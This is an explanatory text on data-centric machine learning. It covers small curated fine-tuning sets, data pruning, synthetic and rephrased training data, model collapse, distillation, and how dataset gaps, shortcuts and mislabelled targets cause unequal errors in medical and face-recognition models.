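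When text is scarce, changing the training recipe can also partly substitute for more data. Kim and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens and found that the best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual setting. With this change, larger models kept improving where the standard recipe had begun to overfit. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. By extending the fitted curves to unlimited compute, they estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method.

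The approach also worked when a pretrained model was trained further on mathematics. With repetition and averaging, 4 billion tokens of mathematical text gave better results than the usual method got from 73 billion. The text was no better than before, so the gain came from model-centric work.

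## Small curated sets and machine-written data

Strict filtering can leave too little text to pretrain a large model. Fine-tuning needs far less text, and a few hundred well-chosen examples can sometimes improve a model more than a hundred thousand ordinary ones. The usual explanation is that the examples draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining and add almost no knowledge. In many of these small sets, another model wrote the answers, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes from data at all.

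### A thousand good answers

The idea goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The team took a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on 1,000 requests with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote 200 more and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The requests varied widely, but the answers were all written in one helpful style.

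People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test requests with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Those systems differ from LIMA in many ways. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison because it is the same LLaMA base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. People tended to prefer LIMA's answers to Alpaca's.

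Zhou and colleagues explain this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people. One of their results fits this hypothesis. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and the model often lost track of longer exchanges. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%, and so few examples can hardly have taught the model much about the world.

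In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the answers. Removing the quality filters lowered their score by half a point on a six-point scale. But when raters pick the answer they prefer, they reward tone and layout, which a small dataset can teach but which matter less on tests with right and wrong answers.

### Contest mathematics

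In early 2025, two teams tried the same approach on mathematics. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a predecessor of Qwen3, and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-question contest for strong high-school students.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted entries, then every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They chose 1,000 of these across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning. Training a model on these 1,000 questions took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

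In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 817 problems from tens of millions, keeping only those that strong reasoning models often got wrong. From solutions written by people and several models, they selected those that explained the difficult steps and included checks of the results. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on this set and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same model on two larger public sets.

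| Study | Fine-tuning set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (contest problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| s1 | 1,000 selected | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| s1 | All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| LIMO | None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | 100,000 ordinary solutions | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| LIMO | 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | 817 selected | 57.1% | 94.8% |

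The two studies scored the same starting model differently, so only rows from the same study are comparable. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the selected s1 set beat the random one by four questions and lost to the full pool by one. That one-question gap is well within chance. Careful selection matched the full pool with 2% of the examples and cut training from 394 chip-hours to 7. It saved no work in writing the solutions, because Gemini had to write all 59,000 before the team could choose among them.

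An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 training set correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn to reason at length. They also found that adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise have stopped reasoning raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, with no further training.

Ye and colleagues provided the best evidence that pretraining supplies the ability when they fine-tuned the older Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer Qwen2.5 model. The two have the same architecture and size, but Qwen2.5's developers had improved the pretraining data, especially the mathematics and code. The result therefore supports the value of good pretraining data as much as that of small fine-tuning sets. However, the comparison doesn't include the older model's score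 before fine-tuning, and the two models differ in more than the quality of their pretraining text.

### What more examples add

The average AIME score hides a difference between questions. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, collect published scores for the hardest AIME questions, again from models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Fine-tuning examples | Score on the hardest questions |
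|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% |
| 114,000 | 47.9% |
| 1 million | 64.9% |

The score dips at 114,000 examples, possibly because the sets come from different sources, but a thousand examples were clearly not enough here. A model that almost never solves a kind of problem may have little ability for training to bring out.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such datasets, changing one step at a time and fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 31,600 examples each time. (The 114,000 solutions in the LIMO comparison came from an earlier version of the project.) Scores rose steadily as the set grew from 316 examples to 31,600, so the team built one of 1.2 million. The model trained on it scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on the 2025 contest, which the team had not used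 to choose its methods. On this smaller model, the OpenThoughts data produced better results than either the LIMO set or s1.1, a revised version of the s1 set.

Selecting questions carefully still helped. Models trained on code questions from the two best sources scored about five points higher than models trained on the same number of questions from 16 sources. Keeping difficult questions, or those that drew long answers, also raised scores, but filtering out answers that looked wrong did not significantly improve scores. Careful selection and large datasets worked together, and the experiments give little support to the idea that a few hundred examples are the best amount.

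Developers of the strongest reasoning models went beyond small sets. The s1 model's 56.7% is well below the 72.6% of a model of similar size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, and below the 79.8% of DeepSeek-R1, which also went through reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey from August, describes a similarly long process for LG's EXAONE-4.0: joint training on chat and reasoning, several rounds of learning from preferred answers, reinforcement learning, and long tool-use examples with feedback from running the tools. Reasoning may already be latent in the pretrained model, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also says, but drawing it out fully seems to take far more than a thousand examples.

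### Keeping the hard examples

Both mathematics teams discarded easy problems. The theory behind this choice comes from work on data pruning, which means removing examples from a dataset and training on the rest. Pruning methods usually rank examples by difficulty alone, unlike the methods for valuing single examples.

In Ng's pill inspection example, a pill is defective if its scratch is longer than 2.5 millimetres. In a set of 1,000 correctly labelled photographs with scratches spread evenly from 0 to 5 millimetres, the only two that matter show the longest scratch that passed and the shortest that failed. The labels of the other 998 follow from these two. With 10,000 photographs, the two nearest the limit would be about ten times closer together in scratch length, so the model's error would shrink about tenfold, but still only two photographs would matter.

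Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out the same effect for a simple linear classifier with many inputs in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. They call an example hard if it is close to the boundary between classes. With randomly chosen examples, the error falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of examples, and each new example adds less information about the boundary than the last. If a team keeps only the hardest examples, and keeps a smaller share of its pool as the pool grows, each example continues to add information, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept.

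Pruning saves training compute, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples a team must collect and rank. In this setting, no method can make the error fall faster than about 1/P, where P now counts the whole pool. For each extra batch of hard examples to halve the error, the pool they come from must at least double each time.

When data are scarce, the advice reverses and easy examples are the better choice. They show roughly where the boundary is, while a handful of borderline cases can lead the model to overfit. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a neural network on parts of CIFAR-10. They also found that a model pretrained on a large image collection did as well with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it, which agrees with the results from language models.

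The exponential gain depends on a nearly perfect ranking. Ranking requires a preliminary model, and if that model's boundary is 10 degrees off the true one, in theory keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, the team could drop only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, even with the best rankings, and the rankings made rare classes rarer until the team corrected for it. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking by score generally fails when a team keeps 30% or less of the data, which is where the large savings would be. Wrong labels are another risk, because mislabelled photographs also rank as hard.

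In later theoretical work, Dohmatob and colleagues compared four situations and found that keeping a small, hard subset was best only when data was plentiful and labels were accurate. In the other three, using all the data was best. They apply this to mathematics by treating the base model as accurate on ordinary AIME questions and inaccurate on the hardest ones. The explanation is plausible, but their proofs concern linear classifiers, and they did not measure the corresponding quantities in a language model.

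In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) analyzes a linear model with N inputs trained on squared error. The classification error falls in proportion to √(N/P) when the model trains on all P examples, but in proportion to N/P when it trains on only the 2N hardest, provided that the labels and the difficulty ranking are perfect. A model with 40 inputs would therefore need only the 80 hardest examples, however large the pool. The slower rate is typical of squared error and similar loss functions, so a team might get some of the same gain by changing the loss, which is part of the model recipe.

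### Textbooks and rewritten pages

Pretraining needs billions of examples, far too many for a team to write or check by hand. In 2023 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-3.5 write about a billion tokens of programming textbooks and exercises. They combined these with about 6 billion tokens of filtered code to train phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters. It solved about half the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, and did better than many larger models.

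A model that writes textbooks from memory tends to repeat itself and can include only facts it learned in training. Many developers therefore have a model rephrase existing web pages, so that the facts come from the page and only the presentation changes. For example, a page about removing rust from a chisel could become a list of questions and answers. Nemotron-CC produced about 2 trillion tokens this way.

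*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, published by Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues in April 2026, was the first systematic comparison of these methods. They generated more than a trillion tokens for it. In each run, they trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, normally half rephrased text and half original web text, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The model scored 13.8 when trained on DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset they tested.

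| Instruction to the rewriting model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problem with solution | 15.3 |
| Table with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.3 |
| Summary | 13.0 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.1 |

The instruction mattered more than the size of the rewriting model. For the word problems, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters gave a score of 15.3, and one with 27 billion gave 14.8. That gap is close to the variation between repeated runs, so the larger model was probably no worse, but it did not justify the extra compute. The result also held for a student with 6.2 billion parameters, which scored 16.9 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter and 16.7 with the 27-billion-parameter one.

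When two models with 1.7 billion parameters each wrote word problems as training data, variety mattered more than neatness. Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, while SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time. The model trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 texts began with "Problem:".

Rephrasing also made poor pages useful. A student trained only on the best-rated FineWeb pages scored 11.8. Replacing half of them with rewritten versions of the worst-rated pages raised the score to 13.0.

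The team used these findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 chip-hours. The version that turns pages into tables scored 17.2. Part of the lead over ordinary text comes from resemblance to the tests. In one comparison, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to an average of 12 tests. Rephrased text did worse than DCLM on everyday common sense. In every format, models did better when half of their training text was original.

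### Training on generated text again and again

Machine-written text also reaches the web, where developers collect it to train new models. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. The text grew worse with each generation until it was close to nonsense, a decline they called model collapse.

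When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 concerns chisels, and a model that copies these proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions chisels is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn about chisels from them, and neither can any model after it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that such experiments discard the old data at every step, whereas on the real web new text is added to the old. They trained sequences of small language models on short children's stories. The loss on test stories rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data.

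For a linear model, the difference between replacing old data with generated data and accumulating both can be calculated exactly. If generated data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If the data accumulate, the error added by generation i shrinks as 1/i², and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original. If the dataset grows but contains only the newest model's output, the error falls between the two.

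| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Keeping the real data in the training set bounds the error, but generated text can still increase it, and a 64% increase would matter to most developers. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" text in the language experiment was itself a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

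None of these experiments included the selection that developers normally do. Dohmatob and colleagues show for linear classifiers that checking generated labels and discarding doubtful ones can prevent collapse, provided the checker is more reliable than the model that generated the labels. Rephrasing is safer because each generation starts again from pages that people wrote.

### Data or teacher

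Training a model on another model's output is called distillation, and the model that writes the examples is the teacher. Distillation makes it harder to tell whether a gain came from better data or a better model, a distinction that data-centric machine learning depends on. The s1 team kept Qwen's architecture and changed only the data, so by the usual definition the gain came from data. But the teacher, Gemini, wrote the reasoning in that data, and the finished model scored 56.7% on AIME, close to Gemini's own 60.0%.

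One view is that the gains from distillation come from the data, whether a person or a model wrote them. The LIMA researchers wrote answers by hand, and their result was credited to the data rather than to the people who wrote them. A better teacher also does not always produce a better student. Guha and colleagues' students scored higher with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself beat QwQ by 8 to 23 points on three of their tests. If students just absorbed their teacher's ability, R1 should have produced the better ones. On this view, distillation strengthens the data-centric claim because a team can now generate the data it needs instead of searching for them.

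The opposing view is that the dataset only transfers a gain from one model to another. DeepSeek made R1 good at mathematics by using reinforcement learning, a change to the training recipe. When it fine-tuned a Qwen model on 800,000 examples, much of that improvement reappeared in the Qwen model, and an outside observer would attribute it to better data. The same doubt applies to Millidge's comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2, because other models wrote part of Qwen3's training data. If this view is right, studies that compare data with recipes credit data with some progress that originally came from better recipes and more compute used on other models.

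The compute used to generate the text is also easy to overlook. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, training one student takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, or roughly four days on a single high-end chip. Generating its rephrased text would take at least eight days on the same chip, and more than 15 months with the most compute-intensive method. The comparison between datasets holds the student's training compute equal but doesn't count the compute used to generate the text or to train the model that wrote it. A fairer comparison would divide both among all the students that use the text.

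Experiments that change only the teacher or only the questions can separate some of their effects. With Gemini as the teacher throughout, choosing the 1,000 examples carefully instead of at random raised the AIME score by 13 points, a gain due to data work. In OpenThoughts, with R1 writing all the answers, the best source of code questions beat the worst by 17 points on average. With the questions fixed, replacing R1 with QwQ added about two points, but replacing it with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus lowered scores by 11 to 13 points. A good teacher was necessary, but among good teachers, the choice of questions mattered more than the choice of teacher.

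With rephrasing, more of the improvement can be credited to the data, because the original page supplies the facts and a small model rephrases as well as a large one. Even so, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many as each student. A company that can download such a model gets better data at a modest price, but anyone measuring progress across the whole field should also count the teacher's training recipe and compute.

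## Gaps in the data and unequal errors

Most of the experiments so far compare datasets by an average score on a fixed test. A model can do well on average and still fail for some of the people it serves. Suppose a hospital uses a model that is wrong in 2% of common cases, which make up 95% of the total, and in 30% of rare ones. Its overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. From this figure alone, the hospital could not tell that the model misjudges almost a third of one group of patients.

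Developers who work to lower the average error have little reason to close such a gap. Cutting the error on the common cases from 2% to 1.5% lowers the overall figure by about half a point. For the same gain from the rare cases, they would have to cut the error there from 30% to 20.5%. The gap is also hard to measure, because a test set of 1,000 cases has only 50 of the rare ones. If the model gets 15 of those wrong, its true error rate on rare cases could be from about 17% to 43%.

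Models often do worse when the data they are used on differ from their training data, a difference called distribution shift. The dust on the clinics' eye images was an example. A shift is especially harmful after shortcut learning, which *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines as reliance on features that predict the answer in the training data but have no causal connection with the task. In medical images, such features can come from the scanner, the imaging protocol or a particular hospital's routines.

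Three faults in a dataset can cause these failures. Some groups or conditions may be missing, for example if the steel plant took all its photographs during the day shift. The photographs may contain an accidental cue. If nearly all the scratched sheets had passed under one camera, the model could learn to recognise the camera. Or the label may measure the wrong thing. If the plant labelled a sheet as defective whenever a customer returned it, the label would depend partly on how carefully each customer looked. An ordinary test set would not reveal any of these faults, because the plant would draw it from the same photographs. Collecting more photographs in the same way would not fix them.

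### Missing conditions

CLIP, the kind of image model used in the DataComp contest, first attracted attention because it stayed unusually accurate under distribution shift. Researchers built ImageNetV2 by repeating the procedure used to create ImageNet's test set. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new set, but OpenAI's CLIP models lost only about 6.

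CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images, which were more varied than ImageNet's and had captions instead of labels. It also used a contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with their captions, and classified new images using text prompts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

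A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, so they had to allow for accuracy. Their measure is called effective robustness:

ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Here β is the accuracy on shifted images that we would expect from an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. An ordinary model that scores 75% on ImageNet would get about 63% on ImageNetV2. A model with the same ImageNet score that gets 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

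Earlier studies had ruled out dataset size as the explanation, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary labels. Neither was more robust than a typical ImageNet model.

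They then did the reverse. They started with about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, on which CLIP training does produce robust models, and removed almost all the language. They used a network pretrained on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained with all the captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Different prompts and contrastive losses did not explain the robustness either.

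Changing the images greatly affected robustness, while changing only the recipe made almost no difference. Training on captions still helped indirectly, because it let OpenAI use varied images that nobody had labeled.

Fang and colleagues credit the variety of the training images for CLIP's robustness, but their main comparison is between two collections that also differ in other ways. Their models were also much less accurate than the original CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out this limitation and calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

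### Missing people

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified the skin types. The programs made these errors:

| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
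|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women appeared in 21% of the portraits but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Worse photographs from some of the African parliaments could have caused part of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and included many people with darker skin and many with lighter skin. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

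Gaps in the training data are a natural explanation, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not test this because the companies did not disclose what data they had used. They found that two public face collections used as benchmarks consisted of 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned people. A company that tested its program on such a collection could easily have missed the problem.

The results for Face++ suggest that part of the gap came from where the company set the program's threshold for answering "female". The program misclassified fewer than 1% of men of either skin type but a much larger share of women, as it would if it answered "male" in uncertain cases. Lowering the threshold would reduce errors on women and increase errors on men without any new data, but it would not make the program better at telling women from men. IBM's program was the only one that reported confidence scores, and its scores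 were lowest for darker-skinned women.

According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, companies later retrained such models on more varied faces and got better results on darker ones. This fits the missing-data explanation, but it was not a controlled experiment, and the companies may also have changed their training methods. IBM built a new dataset partly from Bollywood films. Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in American cities for $5 gift cards, so an attempt to treat a group more fairly can exploit some of its members.

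### Accidental cues in X-rays

In a collection of chest X-rays from two American institutions, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model could therefore predict the diagnosis fairly well by identifying the hospital, without using any signs of disease in the lungs.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two institutions. They measured its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

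The network's scores within each institution are more revealing. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's, both far below its score on the two combined. Recognising the hospital helps only when the test contains X-rays from more than one. Its value can be worked out from the data. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. If a program ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and ignores everything else, then

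AUC = ½ + (0.91 − 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for a program that ranked chest X-rays by likelihood of pneumonia using only the pneumonia rate at the hospital each came from. A separate network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time.

To test whether this difference between the hospitals caused the problem, the researchers drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both had a rate of 5%, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from its own hospitals. When one had about ten times the rate of the other, the model's score rose at its own hospitals but not in Indiana. The training method stayed the same, so the composition of the data must have caused the difference. However,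 the Indiana set included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to rule out a modest gap even for the model trained on balanced data.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models on data with an even stronger cue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a typical case. All 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from an online collection of images from scientific articles and other web sources, while all 112,120 X-rays of patients without the disease came from the NIH. Anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models lost half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on X-rays from Spain.

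One cue was the letter that marks the left or right side of the body, because its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped these markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the models' predictions shifted towards the diagnosis that usually went with each marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. The models also responded to the position of the shoulders.

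Using simpler networks did not solve the problem, as they lost just as much performance on the new X-rays. The researchers also trained models on a better-matched dataset, in which the X-rays with and without COVID-19 all came from one region of Spain, but these models did poorly on outside data too. The X-rays with COVID-19 still came from a different period and a different range of hospitals than those without. Testing at another hospital can also miss the problem, because some cues work in both places. For example, if men are more likely to have the disease everywhere, a model can perform better at both hospitals by recognising men.

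Later studies have made it easier to check a dataset before relying on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether image sharpness or contrast alone could separate patients with COVID-19 from the others. They could in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset can pass this test and still contain other misleading cues.

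Performance can also drop within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 model that scored an AUC of 0.76 on its first group of patients. It scored 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, with data from a period that ran almost a year longer.

Newer and larger models still rely on shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) reports that many public chest X-ray models, including large pretrained ones, use signs of one disease as evidence for another. The researchers built a program that edits X-rays to add or change a particular finding. When they included the edited images in training, the model stopped using this shortcut. This fix requires knowing which shortcut to target. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026) studies shortcuts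 in a model that learns from medical images and text together.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to predict which patients need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used example of this software with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year.

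The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score where patients automatically qualified for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Because they had received less care, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, even though it predicted costs accurately and did not use race as an input.

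Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on the same patients' records, changing only the label. They examined the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest:

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs among its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
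| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified patients who were both ill and expensive to treat, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of places that would go to Black patients.

The paper's best-known figures describe a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%. They come from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

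The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this difference by 84%, to 7,758, with the rest of the system unchanged.

As with the oily scratches, more data would not have helped. Adding more Black patients would have improved the program's cost predictions for them, which were already accurate. An audit of the records would probably have missed the fault too, because the costs were recorded correctly.

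### Whether unequal error is a data problem

One side of a long dispute argues that models reproduce whatever is in their data, so developers should fix unequal errors by fixing the data. The CLIP experiments, the balanced pneumonia data and the new health label support this view.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, rejects the idea that a model merely reflects its data, calling it "surprisingly sticky" in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021). Hooker argues that choices about the model can create or widen a gap in error rates between groups even when the data stay the same. One such choice is compression, which makes a network small enough for a phone by deleting some of its parameters or storing them less precisely. *Smaller Models Bigger Biases* describes how a team led by Hooker and Nyalleng Moorosi found that compressed image models kept almost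 all of their overall accuracy but did worse on under-represented groups.

Developers can overlook this partly because it may have little effect on the average error. In the example at the start of this section, suppose compression raises the error on the rare cases from 30% to 40% and does not change the error on the common ones. The overall error rises only from 3.4% to 3.9%, which a team might accept in return for a much smaller model.

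Training with differential privacy has a similar effect. It limits how much any one person's record can change the model and adds random noise, to hide whether a particular record was in the training data. Patterns found in only a few records can disappear into the noise, while common ones survive because thousands of records support them. Hooker also points to the length of training, since models tend to learn rare cases later than common ones.

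These results refute the strict claim that a model only reflects its data. The data still contribute to the unequal errors, because compression harms the groups with few examples and so widens a gap that the data created.

Changing the model or training method has been less effective at closing gaps in the studies above. New losses and language supervision did not make ImageNet models robust, and simpler networks did not stop the COVID-19 models from using shortcuts. Such changes are most worth trying when better data do not exist. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* argues that human records often reflect inequalities in society, so developers may be unable to obtain a balanced dataset and may have to add a measure of fairness to the loss.

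Some remedies are also hard to classify as data-centric or model-centric. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, reports that hiding everything outside the lungs in medical images improved the detection of COVID-19. The review lists this as a model-centric method, although it changes the images.

A recent comparison of language models has the same ambiguity. A researcher copied 617 real long-term care records, changing only the pronouns and other gendered words. Google's Gemma summarised the two versions differently, recasting some physical problems as emotional ones when the patient appeared to be a woman. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes that the bias came from one model's training choices and is avoidable. But the two companies used different data and different training methods, so the comparison cannot show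 whether the data or the methods caused the bias.

A third group thinks that both sides pay too little attention to the task and to what people do with the results. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is (… and what it is not)* (2021) gives the example of judges in Kentucky, who overruled a program's recommendation to grant bail more often when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was White. Correcting the program's data would not have changed that. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus go further in an essay in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader, arguing that some problems should not be given to an algorithm at all and that a more accurate model for predicting crime would not address most of the ethical concerns about policing. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences*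 warns that work on removing bias from datasets can distract from more serious harms.

The health programme is a partial test of whether human judgement can correct the bias, because doctors made many of the final decisions. Of the patients who joined the extra-care programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score. The doctors' judgement therefore corrected little of the bias. A better label would have corrected much more, which supports the case for improving the data.

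But choosing the label also meant choosing the task. The health systems wanted to find sick patients, and the developers built a model to find patients with high costs instead. Changing the label counts as data-centric work under the definition used here. However, an engineer told only to clean the dataset would not have changed it, so the third group can fairly cite this case too.

Data also cannot settle which errors ought to be equal. Suppose a program detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones in every group. In a group of 100 people of whom 50 are sick, it flags 40 sick and 10 healthy people, so 80% of its warnings are right. In a group of 100 with 20 sick people, it flags 16 sick and 16 healthy people, so only half of its warnings are right. Researchers have proved that, except in special cases such as perfect prediction, no program can equalise both the error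 rates and the share of warnings that are right when sickness is more common in one group than the other, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

### When added data closes a gap

Several recent trials have tested the simplest data remedy, which is to add examples from the group on which the model does worse. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) started with 1,000 intensive-care records from the source where the model would be tested and added 1,000 from another source. It tried choosing the source that would most improve the balance between groups, and choosing the one with the most patients from the group it aimed to help. Neither rule reliably improved that group's results. One likely reason is that records from another hospital also reflect that hospital's patients, equipment and habits, so adding them fills one gap but introduces a distribution shift.

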